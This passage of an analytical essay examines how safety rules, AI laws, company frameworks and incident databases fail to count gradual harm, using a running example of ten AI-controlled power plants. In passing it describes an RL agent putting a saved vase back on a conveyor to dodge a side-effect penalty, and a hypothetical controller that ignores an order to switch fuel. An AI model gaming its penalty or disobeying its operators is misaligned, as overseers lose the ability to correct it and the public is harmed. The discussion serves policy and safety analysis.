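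Subtracting lives saved also distorts the comparison with accidents. An inquiry into an explosion would not subtract the hospital patients the plant had kept alive from the number of workers killed. If the analyst did this only for emissions, emissions would count as minus 30 deaths a year (20 caused less 50 prevented) and explosions as 1. It is clearer to record 21 deaths caused and 50 prevented, and to note that a filter would avoid 18 of the 21.

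## Setting limits that catch accumulation

A regulator who knows that the ten plants cause 21 deaths a year still has to decide how many to allow. Many rules limit each act separately, so that no single plant, product or decision may do more than a set amount of harm. If each of n acts does harm h, and h is below the limit, every act passes and the total is:

Total harm = n × h

Such a rule doesn't restrict n, so it doesn't restrict the total either.

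Suppose the regulator approves any plant whose emissions cause no more than 2 deaths a year. All ten plants pass, and so would a hundred, which together would kill 200 people a year. An operator whose proposed plant would cause 3 deaths a year could get approval by splitting it into two half-sized ones.

Limits on short periods have the same weakness. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits the public's exposure from a site it licenses to 0.002 rem in any hour (100 rem make one sievert). Someone who received that dose every hour for a year would get about 17.5 rem, or 175 times the annual limit of 0.1 rem. The annual limit controls the total, and *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) reports that the NRC now wants to delete the hourly limit as duplicative.

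### Budgets for a period and a population

A harm budget instead limits the total harm a system does to a set population over a set period, such as 20 deaths a year from emissions among the region's 2 million residents. An eleventh plant could open only if the other ten emitted less.

If the budget restarts every January, an operator can use up one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January. A limit on the rolling total prevents this. The NRC's proposal would let nuclear workers receive up to 10 rem in a single year, twice the usual limit, as long as their total for that year and the previous four is no more than 25 rem.

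A budget for a whole region also needs a limit on the risk to any one person. If all the smoke settled on one village, the region would still be within its budget even though each villager's risk of dying had doubled.

The ten operators can't manage the budget separately. If each promised to cause no more than 2 deaths a year, five new operators could make the same promise and raise the total to 30 without anyone breaking it. Each operator also has data on only one plant, and its AI controller can change only that plant's output. The regional regulator has to manage the budget because it receives measurements from every plant and can order any of them to emit less.

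The regulator can then give each operator a share of the limit. If operators could trade their shares, the reductions would happen where filters are cheapest. But a plant upwind of a town might buy shares from one on the coast, and more people would then breathe the smoke even though total emissions stayed the same. Defining the shares in estimated deaths rather than tonnes of smoke avoids this.

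### Comparing each year with the one before

A rule can limit a total and still miss a gradual loss if its baseline moves. Suppose an automated planning system gives land to warehouses and data centres, and the area where people can live shrinks by 3% a year. An inspector compares each year with the one before and objects only if the loss exceeds 5%. The share of the original area left after n years is 0.97ⁿ, so half has gone when:

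0.97ⁿ = 0.5, which gives n = ln 0.5/ln 0.97 ≈ 23 years

After 50 years only 22% of the living space is left, and the district has passed every inspection. The record even seems to improve, because 3% of a shrinking area is a smaller loss each year. If the district began with 1,000 square kilometres of living space, it lost 30 in the first year and fewer than 7 in the fiftieth.

An inspector who compared every year with the original 1,000 would object in the second year, when the loss reached 5.9%. But a comparison with this fixed baseline also includes changes the system didn't cause. Suppose the sea causes the loss of 2% of the land each year and the planning system only 1%. Without the system, 364 square kilometres would be left after 50 years instead of 218. The system is therefore responsible for losing 146 square kilometres, but an inspector using the fixed baseline would attribute all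 782 to it.

The fairest comparison is with what the district would have been without the system. By that measure, the system's own effect exceeds 5% of the original area in the sixth year. But nobody can observe the district without the system, so the inspector has to estimate the erosion, perhaps from a similar stretch of coast.

### Side-effect penalties in AI research

AI researchers faced the same choice of baseline from about 2018. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a high reward, and researchers wanted to stop agents from damaging things the reward didn't account for. One remedy was to subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent changed the world, which required researchers to define what counted as a change. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative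 reachability. It applies when an agent makes some states of the world harder to reach than they would be under a baseline. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state with the vase intact.

The table shows three possible baselines and what each would charge the planning system over 50 years.

| Baseline | What it compares the present with | Charge for lost living space | Main weakness |
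|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the agent found it | 782 square kilometres | The agent gains by stopping changes that nature or other people make |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | 146 square kilometres | The agent can gain by undoing its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | 1% of the remaining area each year, or 261 square kilometres in all | Past damage becomes part of the next comparison |

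The inaction baseline can give an agent a motive to undo its own work. For example, an agent may earn a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid a penalty for changing the outcome. Stepwise inaction removes that motive. It also penalizes the planning system more than the inaction baseline does, because it counts land that the sea would have taken later anyway.

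*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* acknowledges that stepwise inaction also fails to penalize the agent for side effects that would occur if it did nothing. On a winding road, a car whose controller does nothing will crash, so damage to the car can count as something that would have happened anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task. Similarly, if "doing nothing" leaves each of the ten plants burning fuel at its current rate, the baseline includes their routine emissions, and the controllers incur no penalty for them.

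*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) uses a related method, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which penalises an action for changing what the agent could achieve afterwards. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent receives:

Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s, and a₀ is doing nothing. Qᵢ measures how well the agent could still pursue some other goal i after its action. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. In small simulated worlds, agents avoided damage and still completed their tasks even when the researchers chose the other goals at random.

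A penalty like this does not cap total harm. If an action earns a reward of 5 and incurs a penalty of 3, the agent gains every time it takes the action, and the harm keeps adding up. Raising λ far enough would stop this, but might also stop useful actions.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) places Turner's method within research on preventing AI systems from gaining too much power. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers studying agents built on language models have mostly looked for side effects when testing finished systems, for instance by replacing their real tools with simulated ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses Turner's penalty but adjusts λ while the agent is running, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This is closer to a harm budget, but it still allows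 total harm to grow as the agent takes more actions.

### Separate limits for quick and slow deaths

In 1986 the NRC adopted one safety objective for sudden deaths and another for cancer. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, sets them out:

- For an average person within 1 mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
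- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed translates these objectives into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer. Because the objectives are separate, an operator can't make up for too many cancers with a good accident record.

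By the same numbers, smoke from one of the ten power plants adds a risk of 1 in a million, half the allowance for slow deaths. All ten add 10 in a million to the same residents, five times the allowance, but every plant meets the objective because it applies to each plant separately. If the ten people who die in an explosion come from a group of 2,000 living within a mile, each member of that group faces a yearly risk of 5 in 100,000, which is 100 times the allowance for prompt deaths. The regulator would then reject the plants because of explosions that kill 1 person a year, but accept smoke that kills 20. The neighbours have a strong complaint about the explosions, but limits on individual risk can't replace a limit on the total.

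The NRC's own advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective limits individual risk and takes no account of how many people a plant affects. The committee's 1980 proposal had also limited total expected cancer deaths from accidents. The limit was 10 deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly what a large plant generates in a year, and the goal was fewer than 2. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant generating the same amount would kill between 10 and 200 people. If each of the ten plants generated a quarter of that electricity in a year, its 2 deaths from smoke would come to 8 per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, within the limit but well above the goal.

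The 1980 proposal gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An explosion that killed 10 people would count as about 16 deaths, or 1.6 times the actual number. The plants' explosions would need to be weighted twentyfold to matter as much as their smoke.

The 1986 cancer objective refers to a plant's "operation", which could include routine releases. In practice, the NRC checks both objectives mainly by estimating how often severe accidents would happen. Its targets are to keep core damage below once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release of radiation below once in 100,000 years. Routine releases come under the separate dose limits.

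Neither objective covers contaminated land, so an accident that killed nobody but left a district uninhabitable for decades could satisfy both. NRC staff noted in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how serious such contamination could be, but they later advised against setting a numerical goal for it because the effects were too hard to predict.

The 1986 policy is still in force unchanged, but its goals are not conditions for a licence. A draft of Part 53, the NRC's new licensing rules, would have made the health objectives binding. The Breakthrough Institute's *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* opposed this, arguing that the NRC had never intended them as enforceable rules for individual plants. The final rules changed the proposal, according to ANS's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. Applicants who use Part 53 now propose their own measures of overall risk and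 their own targets, as Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* explains. In August 2026 the NRC published a draft guide to choosing them, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*. This flexibility may suit unusual reactor designs, but an applicant could choose a measure that gives little weight to slow harm, so the NRC's review of each measure becomes more important.

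### Daily and annual limits on smoke

American rules limit fine particles to an average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre over 24 hours and 9 over a year, according to Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 Standards Mark Biden Air Quality Win*. A town whose air contained 34 micrograms every day would meet the daily limit but have almost four times the annual one. Another town might have 5 micrograms on most days and 100 on ten days of wildfire smoke each year. Its average of 7.6 would meet the annual limit, but it would exceed the daily one.

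These limits apply to the air people breathe, which contains particles from every source, so they can catch a build-up that limits on individual plants would miss. But they cap a concentration rather than a number of deaths. If the region's air contained 8 micrograms before any of the plants opened, about 60 such plants could operate before it reached 9, and their smoke would kill about 120 people a year.

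The annual limit was 12 micrograms until the EPA tightened it in 2024. The agency later tried to abandon the stricter limit, but a federal appeals court rejected the attempt in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). The EPA still hadn't officially identified the places that exceed the stricter limit. In July another court ordered it to do so by 6 February 2027, according to *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026), published by the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity.

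### Does every large system fail?

A critic could object that if deaths from smoke count as failure, then every electricity grid, road network and hospital system is a failure, because each causes some deaths. A regulator would have no use for a test that every system fails.

This objection equates causing harm with exceeding a justified limit, which safety analysts don't do with accidents. The NRC sets a meltdown frequency that it considers low enough, rather than rejecting every reactor that could melt down. An analyst can likewise record 20 deaths from smoke without deciding that the plants fail. Whether they fail depends on the limit and on what the operators could have done to prevent the deaths.

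The test for this in British safety law is whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE adds rough numerical boundaries. It normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below about 1 in a million, it usually requires no further precautions. Between those levels, operators have to reduce the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

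One plant's smoke adds a risk of 1 in a million, so an operator who considers only that plant can claim to have done enough. Together the ten plants add 1 in 100,000, which means the operators have to look for further precautions. Explosions expose a plant's ten regular staff to a yearly risk of 1 in 100, ten times the highest that HSE would normally tolerate for workers.

The filter that removes 90% of emissions would prevent 1.8 deaths a year at each plant, a benefit of $18 million a year at $10 million per statistical death. If the filter costs $5 million a year, an operator who doesn't fit one fails the test, even if the plant meets every numerical limit on pollution. If it costs $1 billion a year, more than 50 times the benefit, the operator can leave it out and pass, though the smoke will still kill 2 people a year. A plant with the filter causes 0.2 deaths a year and can also pass.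 Large systems can therefore pass the test while still causing harm, though some will fail because they could have reduced that harm cheaply.

The critic still has a point about vagueness, since people disagree about which precautions are reasonable. American radiation rules have a similar principle, "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that operators must keep doses below the maximum and also keep trying to lower them. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish the second duty but keep the maximum doses. Companies had complained that "reasonable" was subjective and that inspectors had used it to demand precautions the risk didn't justify.

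The NRC also argues that ALARA can add costs "without a measurable safety benefit". The lack of a measurable benefit is weak evidence against a precaution that reduces small doses, because nobody could expect to measure the benefit even if it were real. Similarly, a filter that prevented most of the deaths from the ten plants' smoke would not measurably change the number of deaths in the register.

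Kriha and colleagues note that the NRC considered setting a dose below which radiation would officially be safe and found that the evidence didn't support one. Yet its proposal would let operators ignore any public dose below 0.025 rem a year. Suppose a million people each received 0.024 rem a year. Their collective dose would be 24,000 person-rem, and at a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, it would cause about 12 deaths for each year of exposure. The NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable price for reducing exposure, which is about $10 million per death. At that price, avoiding the collective dose would be worth about $125 million a year. But an operator could decline to do the calculation, because no individual's dose would be high enough to require it. Nuclear plants don't expose anything like a million people to that much radiation, and calculations from such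 small doses are uncertain. Still, the exemption is flawed, like any limit on each exposure, because it ignores how many people are exposed.

In *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, calls the proposal deeply flawed and asks the NRC to redo or abandon it. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. In July, the NRC expected to finish its own rule within months.

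A regulator could keep the duty to reduce harm but make it less vague by stating in advance how much operators must spend to prevent a given amount of harm. Operators who must adopt any precaution costing less than, say, $20 million per death prevented can work out what the regulator will demand. The NRC's figure of $5,200 per person-rem could be used this way if operators also had to apply it to small doses that reach many people.

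### A monitoring procedure

Once a regulator has set a budget, checking whether the system stays within it requires an indicator, a comparison group, a trigger for action and a person responsible. Suppose all ten plants install the filter, which reduces the deaths from their smoke to 2 a year, and the regulator sets a budget of 3 deaths a year to allow for maintenance and breakdowns. The table shows a possible procedure for the plants and another for the shrinking district.

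| | Smoke from the ten plants | Living space in the district |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Particles measured in each chimney, converted into estimated deaths over the latest 12 months | Area where people can live, from land records and satellite images |
| Comparison group | Air monitors upwind, and a similar region without the plants | A similar stretch of coast without the planning system |
| Trigger | At 2.4 deaths, operators switch to cleaner fuel. At 3, they reduce output | When the system has cost the district 3% of its original area, it stops approving new sites until a review. At 5%, it takes no more land |
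| Person responsible | A named official at the regional regulator who can give orders to all ten operators | A named planning official who can suspend the system |

The indicator for smoke has to be exposure, since nobody could identify which deaths it caused. Even exposure is hard to measure directly, because ten filtered plants add less than 0.02 micrograms to air that already contains about 8. Instruments in the chimneys give a clearer reading, and the analyst can use the upwind monitors to check whether the air quality model is roughly right. For the district, the analyst should keep the original area on file alongside the comparison with the other coast. Otherwise a later inspector could restart the count from whatever area is left.

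Triggers work better in stages, with the required action for each stage written down beforehand. The NRC's proposal does this for workers. Employers must train anyone likely to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor the individual doses of anyone likely to exceed 0.5 rem, a tenth of the limit. For radioactive releases from a plant, the proposal would raise the first trigger from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. An operator who exceeded it would have to report data annually and consider whether any remedy was worth its cost. Having to consider a remedy is a weak requirement, so a budget for the ten plants would need at least one trigger that forces a reduction.

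The responsible official needs the authority to act before anyone can prove that the emissions killed a particular person. Officials may have good reason to let the plants exceed the budget, for instance to keep heating on during a severe winter. If they do, they should record the reason, the expected number of extra deaths and the date by which emissions must fall again.

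## What AI laws, company frameworks and incident registers count

The regional regulator in the running example would record 20 deaths a year from the ten plants' smoke, because it set a harm budget and measures emissions against it. Most government and company rules for AI would count none of these deaths. AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they test new models for. Some laws require developers to report certain incidents to the state, and a few organisations keep public registers of harm that AI has caused.

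Several of these rules cover only the largest general-purpose models, but a program that runs a power plant could be small. To test every rule fairly, suppose all ten controllers run on one of these large models, which chooses the fuel to burn.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides which model abilities to watch most closely. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it based partly on a similar framework from Meta.

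| Criterion | What OpenAI means by it | Does the smoke meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from advanced AI to severe harm | Yes, through the choice of fuel |
| Measurable | Tests of a model's abilities can closely track the potential for the harm | No. The toll depends on fuel and filters, not on how able the controller is |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Only after 100 years, when the total reaches 2,000 deaths |
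| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 | No. Power plants polluted the air long before AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it | No. The deaths are spread over years, and a filter would prevent most of them |

The last criterion includes some slow harms because of the word "or". OpenAI's full definition covers harms that are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate", however long they take. Smoke that caused a fatal disease 20 years later would meet the criterion, because by the time the first people died, it would be too late to save many others who had already breathed it. OpenAI relies on this half of the criterion to include AI self-improvement, which it calls "potentially irremediable", among the three categories it tracks.

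The definition is also vague about timing, because it applies to an outcome "once realized" without specifying which outcome. If the outcome is that the plants burn dirty fuel, the deaths come much later. If the outcome is 2,000 deaths, people have already felt the harm by the time it is realized. OpenAI can hardly intend the second reading, because it would make every harm instantaneous, and the criterion would then exclude nothing.

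The timing criterion is therefore a smaller obstacle for gradual harm than it first seems, because the smoke would fail the "measurable" and "net new" tests even if it killed everyone on the same afternoon. Those two tests suit OpenAI's purpose of deciding which abilities to examine before it releases a model. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. The five criteria were not designed to serve as a safety analyst's list of losses.

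### What became of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, also tracked persuasion, the AI risk most like smoke in that it can affect many people slightly. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, saying that it didn't fit the criteria and that many of its challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company relies on instead: its published rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. Investigators can find an influence operation because somebody is running it, but they are much less likely to find a chatbot that shifts millions of users' opinions slightly in one direction without anyone having planned it.

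A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI again listed persuasion as a risk, now under the name "harmful manipulation". It did so in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published to show how it complies with new laws in California and Europe. The framework covers four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for each of the first three, but gives none for manipulation and calls its approach there "exploratory".

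OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release may work better against manipulation than testing it beforehand. This is probably right for harm that accumulates, since no test before release can show what a year of conversations does to a user. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations was an example of such monitoring. But monitoring protects people only if someone has to act on the results, and OpenAI hasn't stated how much manipulation would make it change or withdraw a model.

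OpenAI may soon replace the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that it would revise the framework. The announcement followed a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra was dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the revision as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023.

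The changes OpenAI has described concern monitoring, alignment and security, not slow harm. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*. Its list of safety announcements, *Safety*, shows no new version between 7 October and 9 November.

### "A single incident" in American law

OpenAI's newer framework defines systemic risk to include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, "arising from a single incident". The phrase comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the state enacted in September 2025.

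The statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following":

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
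- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's version leaves out serious injuries, but it introduces the single-incident test with the word "including". OpenAI therefore treats a single incident as only one example of systemic risk, whereas the statute makes it a condition.

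The ten plants' smoke kills 20 people a year, so the total passes 50 during the third year and reaches 600 after 30 years. The smoke never meets the definition, because the deaths don't come from a single incident. An explosion at one plant wouldn't meet it either, because it kills only 10 people, and California's legislators wanted to cover catastrophes, not ordinary accidents. But their definition would exclude the smoke even if it killed 5,100 people, though it could include an explosion that killed 51.

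A lawyer might argue that the smoke is one very long incident, since the statute doesn't define "incident". American insurers settled a similar question by defining an "occurrence" in their standard business liability policy as an accident, including "continuous or repeated exposure to substantially the same general harmful conditions". California's legislators didn't use similar wording, and they seem to have had sudden events in mind, because the state's reporting form must include the date of the incident.

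Even with that wording, the smoke would not involve any of the three listed behaviours. Murder comes closest, but a modern court would look for an intention to kill, or something near it, and would probably not find it in a controller that burns a permitted fuel. Engels had a broader view of murder, which included knowingly leaving people in deadly conditions.

The statute can cover some deaths that accumulate gradually. Developers have to report any "critical safety incident", and one type is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. This type has no minimum number of deaths and no "single incident" wording. If a model ignored an order to switch to cleaner fuel and kept burning the dirty one for two years, the resulting deaths could count, but they would not if the model had been doing what its operators wanted. The developer would still need evidence of the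 deaths, which it may never see because the operators hold the emissions records.

New York's law now has the same limitation, but the version from December 2025 did not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares that version with California's law. The December version used the term "critical harm", set the minimum at 100 deaths, and didn't require them to come from one incident. The smoke would have reached 100 deaths at the end of the fifth year, but it wouldn't have met the other conditions, which concerned weapons and crimes.

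In 2026 the legislature replaced this definition with California's. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lowers the threshold to more than 50 deaths but requires them to come from a single incident. This change made the definition worse at covering gradual harm, since the smoke could cause any number of deaths and still not count. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

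Either state could still change its definition. California's Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers the law covers, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office can recommend any amendment in its annual report, starting in 2028.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The laws resemble the company frameworks partly because the frameworks came first. Anthropic published the earliest one in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar documents, and that these became a foundation for regulation, including California's. OpenAI's newer framework in turn takes its definition from a law that drew on company documents.

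Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The 2023 version described these as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. The smoke would take a century to kill 2,000 people, and it comes from a power plant, which could pollute without AI. In the current introduction, Anthropic also states a wider aim, to ensure that its models' benefits to the world exceed their costs. Deaths from smoke would ordinarily count against that aim, but the policy is about managing catastrophic risks.

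GovAI hopes other companies will copy the Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in version 3.0. Companies can write these reports without waiting for an incident, so the format would suit slow harm well if the reports covered it.

Google DeepMind's framework comes closer to counting accumulated harm. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of their interactions with the model. The misuse would also have to add to expected harm on a severe scale. An evaluator applying the threshold would have to look beyond single answers, and could add up small risks to many people. But a shift of 1 percentage point, like the one in the eight-week experiment with covert persuasion, probably isn't "substantial", however many voters it affects. The threshold also applies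 only to misuse, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that has the same effect by accident.

### Indirect harm under European law

The European Union's AI Act has a much lower threshold. It defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms, including a person's death or serious harm to someone's health. A single death qualifies, and the ten plants would be expected to cause one about every 18 days.

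The reporting duty covers high-risk systems, which include safety components used in supplying electricity. A controller that keeps boiler pressure within limits would probably qualify.

"Indirectly" allows for other steps between the system and the death. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of a system that misreads a medical scan, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment and harm the patient. Smoke is also an indirect route, but the controllers in the running example made no mistake, unlike the system in the Commission's example. The Act doesn't define "incident" on its own. The more natural reading is that something has to go wrong before the harm, though a regulator could perhaps treat years of emissions as an incident.

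The deadline raises a second difficulty. A provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The chance that a given plant caused any particular death in the region is about 0.01%, which is too low to count as a reasonable likelihood. But an air quality study could show that the plants very likely caused about 20 of the year's deaths. If regulators accepted statistical deaths, the 10 days would run from the day the provider read the study. That would be better than never recording the harm, though it might not enter the record until years after it began, when someone estimated it.

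The Act has a separate set of rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how they can comply and names the same four risks as OpenAI's newer framework. Under the Code, the speed of a harm can contribute to a risk being systemic but isn't required, so a slow risk can qualify. The smoke still wouldn't qualify, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models.

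The Code handles dates better than the American laws do. A developer who reports a serious incident gives its start and end dates, or the best available approximations, so a report could cover an incident that lasted three years.

### Incident registers

Registers have no legal deadlines to enforce, so their editors can use broader definitions. In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a definition that would include the smoke. It covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems directly or indirectly harms people's health, among other things. The words "use" and "circumstance" mean that harm can count without a malfunction or an event. "One or more" would let an analyst count all ten controllers together, for a total of 20 deaths instead of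 2.

In practice, the OECD finds incidents by searching the news, so the smoke would enter its records only if journalists wrote about it and mentioned the controllers. The best-known register, the AI Incident Database, also depends on the press. Its volunteers and staff have indexed reports of harm and near misses since November 2020. By October 2025 it contained more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added that year.

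An entry in the database can cover more than one event, because journalists sometimes combine related cases into a single story. If a newspaper investigated the ten plants, the database's editors could create one entry for all the deaths. They would have to choose a date for it, and they have acknowledged that harms with no clear date or single event are awkward to index. The entry would count as one incident whether the smoke had killed 20 people or 2,000. A chatbot's insulting reply to one customer could also count as one incident, so counting entries misses most of the difference in harm between such cases.

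In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) used the database to study how AI systems come to hurt people. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Hoffmann works, had already examined more than 200 incidents in depth. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms of harm from those incidents, then checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: misuse, attacks on AI systems, and systems designed to do harm. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", an unintended result of using a system in a particular setting.

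Integration harm describes the smoke well, because nobody attacked or misused the controllers, the controllers made no errors, and their human supervisors missed nothing they were supposed to check. Hoffmann suspects that this mechanism is underrepresented in the database because it makes less dramatic news.

Hoffmann also found that, so far, the risk of harm is only weakly related to how capable a model is, and that many incidents involve systems built for a single purpose. The California and New York laws, however, cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A purpose-built controller for a power plant would take far fewer to train, so neither law would cover it even if it caused an explosion that killed hundreds.

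CSET's researchers count a harm only if they can find "a direct link" between the system's behaviour and what happened. Hoffmann writes that many harms are hard to capture in an incident database because they "do not materialize in discrete instances". The study therefore leaves out harms such as AI's energy consumption, the effect on education when students rely on AI too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Leaving out energy consumption excludes some of the several hundred or more Americans who die each year from the pollution caused by generating electricity for data centres. These omissions are reasonable in a study of incidents, and Hoffmann is open about them, but it would be a serious mistake to treat the database as a measure of all the harm AI does.

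### Why lawmakers prefer events

The table shows when the smoke would reach each rule's minimum number of deaths, and why most of the rules would exclude it anyway.

| Rule or register | Minimum harm | When the smoke reaches it | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands of deaths | After 100 years | The harm isn't new, and tests of ability can't track it |
| California's law, and New York's as amended | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Third year | No single incident, and none of the listed behaviours |
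| EU serious incident | One death | First month | Nothing malfunctioned |
| OECD definition | Any harm to health | First month | None in the definition, but journalists have to report it |

Lowering the minimums would therefore do little to bring gradual harm under these laws. Lawmakers would also have to stop requiring an event, and they have good reasons to require one.

An event gives a reporting deadline a starting point. California allows a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, and New York allows 72 hours. Both require a warning within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A court can establish when a company learned of an explosion and when it reported it, but would struggle to decide on which day the company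 should have known that smoke was killing 20 people a year. It would also struggle to decide whether an estimate of 20 was dishonest because a steeper dose-response curve gives 35.

People can also respond quickly to events. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately paused some of its research runs and later stopped part of its training for two weeks while it tightened security. Under its new monitoring system, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. No procedure like this could detect the harm from the smoke, because the plants look the same from one half-hour to the next.

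Requiring developers to report every small contribution to harm would be unworkable. If severe problems occurred at the rate found in the study of Claude, the developer of a popular chatbot might need to file tens of thousands of reports a day. Officials could read almost none of them and might overlook a report about a weapon.

Lawmakers can also argue that other agencies already deal with slow harm, as the US Navy could when it left occupational health out of SUBSAFE. The argument is fair for smoke, since environmental regulators limit it whether or not an AI system chose the fuel. It is much weaker for the effects of companion chatbots on relationships, which no existing agency clearly covers. Attempts to hold social media companies responsible came mostly through lawsuits, many years after the children involved had started using the apps.

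When officials rely on reports of events, they learn only about the kinds of harm they have asked about. From 2027, California will publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but the smoke from the ten plants would never appear in it. Hoffmann argues that incident reporting helps governments spot new risks and adapt quickly, which is convincing for sudden harms. But if legislators use the same reports to decide where to spend money, harms that never produce an incident will keep missing out on funding, even though nobody has decided that they matter less.

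A rule can set a clear deadline that doesn't depend on an event. California and New York already require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Lawmakers could require annual totals in the same way. Each power plant operator would report its emissions, and the regulator would convert them into deaths using a published method and add up the results. A chatbot company would report how many conversations had a severe potential for harm and how many different users took part in them.

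A court could easily check whether a company had filed its figures and followed the method, so the duty would be as enforceable as existing duties. The figures would be less informative for chatbots than for smoke because, without a dose-response curve, a regulator could tell whether exposure was rising but not how many people it had hurt.

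## When gradual harm shows that an AI system is misaligned

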